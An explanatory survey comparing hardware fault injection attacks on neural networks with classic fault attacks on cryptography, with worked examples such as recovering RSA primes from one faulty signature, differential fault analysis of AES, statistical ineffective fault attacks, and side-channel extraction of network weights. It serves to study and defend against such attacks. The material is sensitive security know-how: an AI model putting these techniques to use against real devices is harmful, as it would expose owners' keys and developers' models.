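# Fault injection attacks on neural networks, compared with fault attacks on cryptography

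## Background: faults, ciphers and neural networks

In a fault injection attack, someone deliberately disturbs a computing device's hardware so that it computes or stores a wrong value, and then exploits the error. The disturbance may be a dip in the supply voltage, a pulse of light, or a program that accesses memory so often that neighbouring cells lose their charge. Cryptographers worked out the first such attacks in 1996 to extract secret keys from devices such as smartcards. Since 2017, researchers have applied the same methods to neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. A fault can make a network give a wrong answer or help an attacker copy it.

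### Faults

A fault is a wrong value or step that a physical disturbance causes in a computation. Faults can be accidental. *SoK*, an introductory survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), traces the literature back to a 1975 paper on satellites, which reported four upsets from cosmic rays in 17 years of operation. Engineers also inject faults deliberately to test how well equipment withstands them. Fault injection is an attack when its purpose is to learn a secret or change a result.

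Most cheap methods work by upsetting a chip's timing. A digital chip works in steps set by a clock signal. Between ticks, signals pass through logic gates and must settle before a storage element captures the result. A drop in voltage slows the gates, and an early tick gives them less time, so the storage element may capture an old or half-finished value. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) cites earlier experiments showing that voltage glitches, clock glitches, overclocking, sustained low voltage and overheating all exploit this same mechanism. Lasers and memory disturbance act more directly. A laser pulse induces a current in the transistors it hits, and repeated access to one row of memory makes cells in nearby rows leak charge.

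Faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault lasts about as long as the disturbance that causes it, so one addition comes out wrong and the next is correct. A permanent fault is damage to the chip, such as a memory cell that always reads 1. A persistent fault falls between the two. *Persistent Fault Analysis on Block Ciphers* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a fault that survives from one encryption to the next but disappears when the device reboots or refreshes the affected memory. In a neural network, a transient fault in a multiplication can spoil one answer, whereas a flipped bit in a stored weight enters the computation for every input until the weights are reloaded.

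Any claim that an attack works depends on a fault model, which states what faults the attacker can cause, where, when and how precisely. Breier and Hou (2022) list the usual models in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*. In the bit-flip model, the attacker picks a stored bit and turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. In the set/reset model, the attacker forces a chosen bit to a given value, which changes nothing if the bit already had that value. In the random-byte model, the attacker can change a particular byte but can't predict its new value. In the instruction-skip model, the attacker makes the processor skip an instruction. Breier and Hou say that most fault attacks on networks assume the bit-flip model. This model generously assumes that the attacker can target an exact bit, so an attack that does severe damage under it may be impossible for someone who can only randomize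 a byte.

Security engineers classify harm as a loss of confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the secrets), integrity (data and results are correct and have not been tampered with) or availability (the system works when its users need it). A fault that reveals a key breaches confidentiality. One that makes a car's network misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign breaches integrity, and one that crashes the device breaches availability. Integrity and availability overlap in neural networks, because a classifier that guesses at random still runs but is as useless as one that has stopped.

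### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher uses a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. In a block cipher such as DES, an American standard of the 1970s, or its successor AES, the sender and the receiver share one key. The cipher splits the message into fixed-size blocks and mixes each block with key material over a series of rounds. The algorithm can be public because the secrecy depends on the key, which in AES has 128, 192 or 256 bits.

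A digital signature does a different job. It lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key and that nobody has altered it since. In RSA, the best-known scheme, the signer has a public modulus N, the product of two large secret primes, and a secret exponent d. The signature on a message x, itself a number below N, is

S = x^d mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone who knows the public exponent e can verify the signature by checking that S^e mod N gives x back. With toy numbers, N = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, the message 4 has the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and 16^3 mod 33 = 4 confirms it. Flip the lowest bit of 16, which makes it 17, and the check returns 29. There is no such thing as a nearly valid signature.

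### What a neural network computes

Neural networks are more forgiving, at least some of the time, and the reason lies in what they compute. The basic unit, the neuron, takes inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias b, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.25, bias 0.1, and inputs 1 and 2 has the sum 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces a score for each class and the network picks the class with the highest score, so a small error in a middle layer often doesn't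 change the result.

A network's structure consists of its layers, their sizes and connections, and its activation functions. Its parameters are the weights and biases. Designers choose the structure, and training sets the parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During inference, which follows training, the parameters stay fixed and the network computes answers for new inputs. Tajik and Ganji (2020) point out in their survey, *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, that an attacker could disturb either stage. Most published fault attacks, however, target inference on a device that already holds the finished parameters.

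Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, and can use a private copy to work out which bit would do the most damage if changed before attacking the real device. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Anyone can have white-box knowledge of a network whose developer has published the weights.

### How one bit changes a parameter

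Parameters sit in memory as strings of bits, and the effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it is.

Many networks store each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction. Apart from a few special cases, the value is ±1.fraction × 2^(E − 127). The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1, so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, E becomes 11111110, or 254, and the parameter becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. With this value in place of the original weight, the output of the neuron above goes from 0.1 to 1.7 × 10^38, and the second input no longer makes any difference. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 instead would have changed it by about 0.00000006.

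Flipping the top exponent bit has the same effect on most trained weights as it does on 0.5. These weights lie between −1 and 1, where nearly every number has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so the flip multiplies the weight by 2^128.

Quantized networks instead store each parameter as a small integer, often of 8 bits, along with a scale factor that many parameters share. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the top bit counts for −128 and the remaining seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number +3 is 00000011. Flipping the sign bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. The error is serious but bounded, because flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 times the scale factor.

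Any claim about how fragile a network is therefore has to specify the number format of its parameters. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) reports that Rakin and colleagues objected to the earliest work on networks because it used floating-point parameters. In that format, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight can be enough to ruin an image classifier. A successful attack on such a network is little evidence about the 8-bit networks that small devices tend to run.

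### Means of injection

An attacker's tool determines which bits they can reach. The table lists the main tools. Its last row covers the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits the user can reconfigure and which several cloud customers may share.

| Means | Access needed | What it disturbs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | The supply line of a device in the attacker's hands | Timing of logic across the whole chip | Low in space, high in time |
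| Clock glitch | An external clock pin | Timing of logic across the whole chip | Low in space, nanoseconds in time |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil close to the chip, which can stay in its package | Currents and timing in the area near the coil | Millimetres in space, nanoseconds in time |
| Laser pulse | A chip with its package opened | Single transistors and memory cells | Micrometres in space, nanoseconds in time |
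| Rowhammer | Permission to run code on the machine, with no physical access | Charge in memory cells near the rows that the code accesses | High in space (down to one bit), medium in time |
| Power-hungry circuits on a shared FPGA | Use of part of the same chip | Supply voltage and temperature, and so the timing of other users' circuits | Low in space, since the voltage drop spreads through the shared supply |

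The precision ratings in the first five rows follow Yuce and colleagues. They do not rate shared FPGAs, so the last row is based on the mechanism that Tajik and Ganji describe, in which users' circuits are separate and have no direct link but draw power from the same network on the chip.

The requirements in the access column have exceptions. Modern processors let software adjust their voltage and clock frequency to save energy, and Breier and Hou describe attacks that push these settings beyond the safe range, which produces the effect of a glitch without a wire or probe. Rowhammer only reaches memory, and the target data must lie in cells that are prone to flip.

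For networks, the tool also determines the kind of fault. Changing a stored parameter requires a memory fault, such as one caused by Rowhammer, while faults in the multipliers, adders and activation functions usually come from disrupted timing, as Tajik and Ganji note. A laser can cause both kinds, but it does not always match the ideal bit-flip model. Using a laser on a microcontroller's flash memory, Dumont and colleagues could set chosen bits to 1 as the processor read them, but could not reset any to 0.

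More precise equipment generally costs more, though the price ranges overlap. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues put equipment for voltage and clock glitches at $50 to $600, electromagnetic equipment at $4,000 to more than $10,000, and lasers at $500 to more than $50,000. They also give success rates of 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and about 100% for lasers. Each rate comes from a separate experiment, so together they are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

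### From smartcards to networks

The idea of using faults against cryptography dates from autumn 1996. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1996), in *On the Importance of Checking Computations*, described theoretically how random hardware errors could break RSA and several other schemes. For one common implementation of RSA, a single faulty signature was enough. Biham and Shamir soon introduced differential fault analysis, which recovers a key by comparing correct and faulty outputs of the same computation. Their attack on DES needed 200 ciphertexts. Anderson and Kuhn, in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, reduced this to fewer than ten, using a fault model that, they claimed, attackers had already implemented on real smartcards.

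For some years, people disagreed about how practical fault attacks were. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton still called their attacks theoretical in the 2001 journal version of their work, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, and knew of no published physical experiments with them. In 2002, researchers used a camera flash and a microscope lens to change individual memory cells. In 2014, another group described Rowhammer, which removed the need for physical contact with the device.

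Research on fault attacks extended to neural networks in 2017, when Liu, Wei, Luo and Xu published *Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network*. One of their two attacks altered a single bias. The other used gradients, which also guide training, to choose weights to change so as to push the network towards a wrong class. They tested both attacks only in simulation, on floating-point networks, and left open whether any physical method could produce the faults they assumed. Breier and colleagues investigated that question a year later using a laser.

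Tajik and Ganji's survey (2020, revised 2021) compared fault attacks on cryptography with fault attacks on neural networks. They found that a typical cryptographic device has one asset, the key, while a neural network has several. An asset here is anything that an attacker gains by reading or changing.

The targets of fault attacks have changed more than the tools. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) lists clock and voltage glitches, lasers and Rowhammer-style disturbances among the methods attackers have used to reverse-engineer network architectures. The evidence has also broadened. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) distinguishes between studies in simulation, on FPGA prototypes and on packaged commercial chips, and warns that fault rates from FPGAs do not carry over directly to the finished chips. Researchers have begun to relax the white-box assumption as well,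 and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) considers an attacker who does not have the weights.

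## How a faulty output reveals a cryptographic key

Cryptographers design ciphers and signature schemes so that nobody can work out the key from correct outputs, however many they collect. That guarantee does not cover wrong outputs. If a fault occurs partway through a computation, the output still depends on the key, often in a way that lets an attacker recover the key with simple arithmetic.

### RSA: one faulty signature factors the modulus

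RSA is secure only if nobody can factor the public modulus N into its two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who has the primes can compute the secret exponent d from the public exponent e. Today's computers cannot factor a modulus of the usual size, but a fault can make factoring unnecessary.

The weakness lies in a shortcut. Computing S = x^d mod N directly is slow, because d is about as long as N. By the Chinese remainder theorem, two remainders, one after division by p and one after division by q, are enough to pin down any number below N. A device can therefore compute two smaller results,

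S₁ = x^d mod p and S₂ = x^d mod q,

and combine them as S = aS₁ + bS₂ mod N, where a and b are constants that depend only on the primes. Both the exponent and the numbers are half as long in each part, so each part costs an eighth of the direct computation and the two together cost a quarter. Boneh and colleagues gave this speed as the reason why most implementations used the shortcut.

Now suppose that a fault spoils S₁ but not S₂, and the device combines them into a faulty signature S′. Since S₂ was right, S′ and the correct signature S leave the same remainder after division by q, so q divides S − S′. Since S₁ was wrong, p does not. The greatest common divisor (gcd) of this difference and N is therefore one of the secret primes:

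gcd(S − S′, N) = q

This version needs a correct and a faulty signature of the same message. Arjen Lenstra noticed that the faulty one is enough if the attacker knows the message. A correct signature satisfies S^e = x mod N, and so gives x back modulo each prime as well. The faulty one still does so modulo q but no longer modulo p. That makes S′^e − x a multiple of q and not of p, and

gcd(S′^e − x, N) = q.

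Euclid's algorithm, the schoolbook method for greatest common divisors, finds q almost at once, even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

In a small example, p = 13 and q = 11, so N = 143, with e = 7, d = 103 and the message x = 5. The device computes S₁ = 8 and S₂ = 4. The constants are a = 66 and b = 78, which gives 66 × 8 + 78 × 4 = 840, or 125 modulo 143, the correct signature. If a fault flips the lowest bit of S₁, the 8 becomes 9, the sum becomes 906, and the device releases 48 instead. The attacker raises 48 to the public exponent and gets 48^7 = 126 modulo 143. Subtracting the message leaves 121, and gcd(121, 143) = 11, so the other prime is 143 / 11 = 13. The secret exponent is then 103, because 7 × 103 = 721 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1)(13 − 1) = 120.

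The attack works with any kind of error in S₁ and any number of errors, whether deliberate or accidental. The other of the two parts must be correct, because if both are wrong, the greatest common divisor will usually be 1 and the attacker learns nothing. The attacker also has to know all of x, including any padding that the signature format adds to the message.

RSA without the shortcut is harder to break this way, but still vulnerable. The device works through the bits of d one at a time and keeps a running product. If a fault flips one bit of that product, the size of the error in the signature depends on the bits of d used in the remaining steps. The attacker guesses a few of these bits, calculates the error they would cause, removes it from the faulty signature and uses e to check whether the result gives back the message. A correct guess yields a few more bits of d. Boneh and colleagues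 estimated that this takes about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit modulus. Each must come from a single flipped bit, which is a much stricter fault model.

### Block ciphers: eliminating key guesses

Block ciphers substitute and shuffle bits. They have no modulus to factor, so computing a greatest common divisor does not help against them. In *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1997) instead guessed small parts of the key and tested each guess against a pair of outputs, one correct and one faulty.

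The test uses two standard parts of a cipher, the S-box and XOR. The S-box is a fixed public table that replaces a small group of bits with another. XOR, written ⊕, compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same key twice cancels the key.

In a toy cipher, the last step looks up a 3-bit value v in the table below and XORs the result with a 3-bit key k.

| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
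|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the secret key k is 6. In one run v is 3, the table gives 6, and the output is 6 ⊕ 6 = 0. The attacker repeats the run with the same message and causes a fault that flips the lowest bit of v, changing it from 3 to 2. The table now gives 5, and the output is 5 ⊕ 6 = 3. The attacker doesn't know v or k, but sees the outputs 0 and 3 and knows which bit the fault flips. For each of the eight possible keys, they undo the XOR and the table lookup for both outputs. The guess k = 0 gives the values 0 and 6, or 000 and 110 in binary. It is wrong because these values differ in the upper two bits and not in the lowest. Only the guesses 5 and 6 give values that differ in the lowest bit alone. A second message, with outputs 1 and 4, eliminates 5.

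In DES, the last of 16 rounds has eight S-boxes, each of which takes in 6 bits that the cipher has just XORed with 6 bits of key. If a fault occurs just before this round, an attacker can use the correct and faulty ciphertexts to work out the differences in an S-box's input and output. Only some of the 64 possible values for the 6 key bits are consistent with both differences. Further faults narrow these down to one value, so the attacker never has to search through whole keys. The attacker doesn't need to know the message, as long as it was the same in both runs.

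AES spreads a fault further, which helps the attacker. The cipher arranges its 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid. Each round puts every byte through an S-box, shifts the rows sideways by different amounts, mixes the four bytes of each column together (except in the last round) and XORs the grid with a round key derived from the main key. If one byte is wrong before the mixing step, all four bytes of its column are wrong after it.

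In *A Differential Fault Attack Technique against SPN Structures* (2003), Piret and Quisquater assumed a fault that gives one byte a random value just before the last mixing step. The wrong byte can be in any of four places in its column and can differ from the right one in 255 ways, so the mixing step can produce only 4 × 255 = 1,020 error patterns, out of more than four billion possible for four bytes. The attacker guesses the four bytes of the last round key that cover the affected positions, computes backwards from the correct and faulty ciphertexts, and keeps the guess only if the difference between the results is one of the 1,020 patterns. Piret and Quisquater estimated that about 1,036 of the 2^32 guesses would survive. In their experiments the average was 1,046, and a second fault in the same column left a single guess in 98% of cases. Recovering a 128-bit key this way takes eight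 faults, two for each of the four columns.

They then reduced the number of faults to two by moving the fault one round earlier. The mixing step of that round turns one wrong byte into four. The next row shift moves these into four different columns, so each column enters the last mixing step with exactly one wrong byte, and one fault replaces four. With two such faults, the attack never left more than 16 candidates for the whole key, left exactly one in 77% of cases, and took a few seconds on a PC. The best earlier attack with random-byte faults had needed about 40 faults.

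Tunstall, Mukhopadhyay and Ali (2011), in *Differential Fault Analysis of the Advanced Encryption Standard Using a Single Fault*, needed only one random byte fault, at the input of the eighth of the ten rounds. Their first step is expected to leave 2^32 possible keys. The second step uses the public rule by which AES derives each round key from the previous one. Because a guess at the last round key also determines the one before it, the attacker can test the guess one round further back, which leaves about 2^8 keys. An attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can try all 256. In an earlier version of the work, *Differential Fault Analysis of the Advanced Encryption Standard using a Single Fault*, Tunstall and Mukhopadhyay (2009) reported that certain faults leave only two keys. Longer keys add little protection. Giraud and Thillard (2010), in *Piret and Quisquater's DFA on AES Revisited*,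 needed two faulty ciphertexts for 192-bit AES and three for 256-bit AES.

These numbers count only the faults that land in the right stage of the cipher, and an attacker with a cheap glitcher will produce many that don't. However, when Piret and Quisquater combined a useful faulty ciphertext with one from too early a fault, no key fitted both, so an attacker can reject such a combination and try another. They estimated that an attacker whose fault is useful once in a hundred attempts would have to test about 10,000 combinations, which is still feasible. The random-byte model is also easy to satisfy. Breier and Hou call it the most relaxed model under which differential fault analysis succeeds.

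### Attacks that need no faulty output

A device can stop the attacks above by checking its result and releasing nothing if it finds a mistake. However, an attacker can still tell whether a fault had any effect by seeing whether the device releases an output.

Suppose an attacker can force one chosen bit of a stored AES key to 0 while the device encrypts. If the output is the same as without the fault, the bit was already 0; if the output changes, or the device returns no output, the bit was 1. After 128 such encryptions, one for each bit, the attacker has the key. Piret and Quisquater call the recovery trivial under this fault model, but the model itself very restrictive, since few attackers can force a single chosen bit.

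*Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) described a safe-error attack, in which key bits leak only through whether the device still gives a correct answer after a temporary fault. The best-known form of this attack exploits a defence against power measurement. An RSA device that processes d bit by bit does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1, so someone who measures its power use can see these multiplications and read off d. To prevent this, designers made the device multiply for every bit and discard the result when the bit is 0. An attacker can now disturb one of the multiplications. If the signature is still valid, the device discarded that result and the bit is 0. Otherwise, the bit is 1. The exponent 103 from the example above is 1100111 in binary, so seven disturbed runs, one for each bit, would give five failures and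 two valid signatures, and reveal d.

*A Countermeasure Against One Physical Cryptanalysis May Benefit Another Attack* (Yen, Kim and colleagues, 2001) describes an attack of this kind on a defence against power analysis. Any random error in the computation is enough, whereas Yen and Joye's original attack required a memory fault with more precise timing and location. The attacker still has to cause an error in one multiplication at a time, and a modern RSA exponent has thousands of bits.

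Christophe Clavier proposed ineffective fault attacks on block ciphers in 2007. One possible target is a device that encrypts every message twice and releases the ciphertext only if the two results agree. In one of the two encryptions, the attacker forces one byte to 0 just before the final XOR with the key. Usually the results then differ and the device releases nothing. If it does release a ciphertext, the byte must already have been 0, so the fault changed nothing. XORing 0 with a key byte gives the key byte, so the attacker can read it directly from the ciphertext. A byte is 0 by chance about once in 256 encryptions, so the attack takes about 256 attempts for each byte of the key. It also requires a fault that sets the byte to 0 every time, which attackers can rarely produce.

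In 2018, *SIFA*, by Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues, removed that requirement. The statistical ineffective fault attack (SIFA) assumes only that a fault is more likely to change some values than others, and the attacker does not have to know which. Suppose a fault turns each 1 in a byte into a 0 with probability one half. The value 0 contains no 1s, so it never changes, while 255, which is eight 1s, stays unchanged once in 256 times. The device releases a ciphertext only when the byte is unchanged, so every ciphertext the attacker collects is correct. But the byte's values are unevenly distributed across those ciphertexts, with 0 occurring in about 3.9% of cases instead of the usual 0.4%.

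To find the key, the attacker guesses the few key bytes that lie between the disturbed byte and the output, and uses each guess to decrypt all the collected ciphertexts back to that byte. The right guess reveals the imbalance in the byte's values, whereas a wrong guess makes all 256 values appear about equally often. Attackers commonly measure the imbalance by squaring the difference between each value's observed share and 1/256, then adding up the squares. The guess with the highest total is most likely correct.

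Dobraunig and colleagues used simple clock glitches to carry out the attack on two software versions of AES and on a hardware co-processor, all protected by encrypting twice and comparing the results. They also defeated a protected version that always returns a ciphertext but makes it useless after a fault. The attack needs more faults, on many different messages, whereas differential fault analysis needs one or two good ones. I still think this is the more worrying result for anyone building a device, because the attack works with cheap equipment and a fault that the attacker barely understands.

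### What the attacks rely on

The calculations differ, but they all rely on a public algorithm, a small secret that stays fixed, exact arithmetic and a way to check a guess.

A public algorithm lets the attacker compute backwards from an output to the place where the fault struck. Of the four conditions, attackers can most easily do without a public algorithm. In *The next Stage of Differential Fault Analysis*, Biham and Shamir (1996) announced a modified fault model that made it possible to find the key in a device whose cipher is completely unknown. Their example was Skipjack, a cipher that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. Anderson and Kuhn claimed that their own attack also worked on unknown ciphers, and more efficiently.

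An attacker can search for a block cipher's key in small pieces. Nobody could search 2^128 keys, but trying 64 guesses for one S-box of DES, or even 2^32 for a column of AES, is manageable. An RSA key is far longer, but the attacker can compute all of it from one prime factor of the modulus. If an attack combines several faults, the key must also stay the same from run to run, because otherwise a guess that one fault eliminated might be correct in the next run.

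With exact arithmetic, the same message and key give the same result down to the last bit, so any difference between two runs must come from the fault. Randomness in the scheme can remove this guarantee. If a signature format adds random padding that the attacker cannot see, the attacker doesn't know x and can't use Lenstra's formula.

Finally, the attacker needs a way to recognise a right answer, such as the public exponent in RSA, the list of 1,020 error patterns in AES, or one message with its ciphertext. Clavier (2007) noted that every known attack with transient faults required knowledge of either the input or the output. The check is less direct in SIFA, where no single ciphertext can confirm a guess and the attacker has to rely on the statistics of many.

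### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could factor N without any fault, so standards bodies have begun to replace RSA with schemes that should resist quantum attacks. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST standardized SLH-DSA, a signature scheme considered conservative because it relies only on hash functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. In *SLasH-DSA*, Boy, Purnal and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used Rowhammer to forge SLH-DSA signatures.

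The scheme uses one-time keys, each made of several chains. Each chain starts from a secret value and applies the hash function repeatedly, and the ends of the chains form the public key. To sign the digit 2, the signer releases the value two steps along a chain, and the verifier keeps hashing it to check that it reaches the known end. Anyone can hash the released value once more to get a signature on 3. To prevent such forgeries, the signer also signs a checksum that falls when the digits rise, so forging a larger digit would require moving backwards along a checksum chain, which nobody can do.

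This protection fails if the same key signs two different values. For example, a key using digits from 0 to 3 might sign 1, 0, 2, 3 and then 2, 1, 0, 3, which both have the checksum digits 1, 2. The attacker then holds the earlier of the two released values on every chain, and can sign any message whose digits are at least 1, 0, 0, 3, position by position, and whose checksum digits are at least 1, 2. This includes the message 1, 1, 1, 3, which the attacker could not have signed using either signature alone.

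SLH-DSA arranges its one-time keys in layers of trees. Each tree has a root value that summarizes it, and a one-time key in the layer above signs that root. Normally the signer computes the same root every time, so the key signs only one value. A bit flip anywhere in the computation of a tree changes the root, so the key above it signs a second value. With enough such signatures, the attacker generates trees of their own until one has a root that they can sign with the secret values those signatures released. They put this tree in place of the real one and can then sign any message without learning the main secret key.

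Earlier researchers had done this with clock glitches on embedded devices. Boy and colleagues did it with software alone, against OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. For one variant of SLH-DSA in its deterministic mode, the attack took an hour of Rowhammer and 151 seconds of computation. Adding randomness to each signature slows such an attack but does not stop it. Against a stronger variant with this randomness, the attack took eight hours of Rowhammer and 1,417 seconds of computation.

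The attacker's program must run on the same processor core as the signing program, and the attack was tested on only one desktop computer, with an older type of memory, DDR4. Once the faults have been induced, the difficulty of forging a signature depends on the variant. The search for a suitable tree took about 2^28 hash computations for the easiest variant, but would have taken an infeasible 2^130 for the hardest. When Boy and colleagues reported the attack in August 2025, the OpenSSL team replied that fault attacks fall outside its threat model.

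## Side-channel observation and fault injection told apart

An attacker can also extract a key without causing a fault, by using side-channel analysis. In the 1990s, when the first fault attacks appeared, cryptographers found that a smartcard's power use and timing depend on the key it is using, so anyone who measures them closely enough can work out the key. Researchers often group side-channel analysis and fault injection together as physical attacks, and attackers combine them, so the two are easy to confuse.

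Side-channel observation and fault injection differ in whether the attacker tries to change the computation and in what the attacker reads. The attacker may read a physical trace (a record of the device's power use, emissions or timing), a correct output or a faulty output.

| | Reads a physical trace | Reads correct outputs | Reads faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computation alone | Side-channel analysis, such as power analysis | Ordinary queries, with no physical attack | Recovering a key after an accidental fault |
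| Disturbs the computation | Timing how long memory takes to repair injected bit flips | Safe-error and ineffective fault attacks | Differential fault analysis, or factoring an RSA modulus from a bad signature |

Everything in the lower row is a fault injection attack, whatever the attacker reads. In the upper row, only the first entry is side-channel analysis. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer or a crash has to cause the fault but doesn't need to read anything, and this kind of attack also belongs in the lower row.

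### Power analysis

A chip draws current when its transistors switch, and how many switch depends on the data. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the steps of a computation from the shape of a power trace. For example, extra multiplications reveal an RSA exponent. Different data cause much smaller variations than different steps do. Attackers exploit these smaller variations with correlation power analysis, which compares many traces.

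The attacker picks an intermediate value that depends on a known input and a small piece of the secret. For each guess at that piece, they calculate the intermediate value for every input and predict the power use. Two common predictions are the Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s in the value, and the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that change when the value overwrites an older one. The guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably right. In AES the piece is one byte of the key, so the attacker tests 256 guesses for each of 16 bytes.

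The same procedure works on a neuron, with a weight in place of the key byte. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight of 3 by the known inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7. The products 3, 6, 15 and 21 contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary, and in a measurement without noise the power use follows the same pattern. A guess of 4 gives predicted counts of 1, 1, 2 and 3, which have a correlation of 0.64 with the measurements. A guess of 5 gives 2, 2, 3 and 3, with a correlation of 0.90. The correct guess of 3 has a correlation of 1, but so does a guess of 6. More measurements of this kind would not separate the two, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of ones.

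### What passive measurement has taken from networks

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. By measuring only power, electromagnetic radiation and reaction time, they recovered the activation functions, the number of layers, neurons and output classes, and the weights. Once they knew the structure, they could also recover an input from a single measurement. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites later work that found limits to the method involving ReLU, the recovery of biases, and errors that spread from one recovered weight to the next.

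Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed such attacks in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*. They found that the attacks depended heavily on the hardware platform and rested on different assumptions about the attacker, so an attack that works on a microcontroller may not work on other chips. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) summarizes their own attack on a commercial FPGA accelerator, in which different operations left recognisable shapes in the trace. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, produced repeating patterns, and ReLU produced sharp spikes. In simpler networks an attacker can count the layers from the repetitions and get clues to their sizes from the timing, though counting is harder on chips that do many operations at once.

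Weights are harder to read than structure, particularly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, because thousands of operations overlap. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights and biases from two small Nvidia GPUs for devices such as cameras and drones. They assumed that the attacker knows the structure and can practise on an identical device. On the older GPU, collecting traces took ten days and aligning them took another one or two. On the newer one, each step took a day. After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computation. At five minutes each, a million weights would take one machine nine and a half years, although the work divides easily among many machines.

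A successor, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), made the measurements more efficient by exploiting a network's repeated use of the same weight on different parts of an input. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, typically with a few hundred thousand traces or fewer, where BarraCUDA had needed millions. The attacker had to choose the inputs and set most of them to zero, so that only one unknown weight at a time affected the result.

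The same work includes a test on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop GPU. An antenna 100 cm away, behind glass, picked up signals that depended on the weights. In each of three matrices, the researchers assumed they knew seven weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The researchers say exploiting this leakage is not yet practical.

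In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) best explain why progress has been slow. They simulated an attacker who knows the target's structure and sees the Hamming weight or distance of every intermediate value without noise. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but could not recover the exact weights of an eight-layer image classifier even with 150,000 traces.

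They found two main causes. The first is that a network discards detail as it computes an answer, so values in later layers vary less and the attacker learns less about the weights from them. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data so that every intermediate value looks random. The second is rounding. In the 16-bit floating-point format they used, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If a neuron's running sum is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two candidate weights that give these products produce identical traces for that input.

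An attacker who only wants a working copy has an easier task. In the same noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces were enough to copy the eight-layer network and match its accuracy. An 11-layer network took 20,000, and for a 21-layer network even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces. Differences in setup may explain why this figure differs from Kraken's. Kraken attacked 8-bit weights with chosen inputs and pooled several uses of each weight, while the simulation used floating-point weights and normally a single use of each per run.

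Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom had worked on BarraCUDA, also point out that BarraCUDA's target had random weights. In their simulation, random weights made the deeper layers harder to read than trained ones did, so neither success nor failure on such a target is a good guide to trained networks. They know of no earlier attack on a device of this kind that extracted every layer of a realistic trained network. So far, passive measurement has revealed network structures and the weights of some layers. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) reported in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that networks on real devices also leak their users' private interactions.

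### What each can damage

A probe beside a chip does not change the chip's output, so observation alone threatens only confidentiality. Fault injection also threatens integrity and availability, because it can change the output or crash the device. The difference is clearest when a network's developer has published its weights. An attacker gains nothing by reading those weights from a trace, but flipping a bit in one of them can still make the network produce a wrong output.

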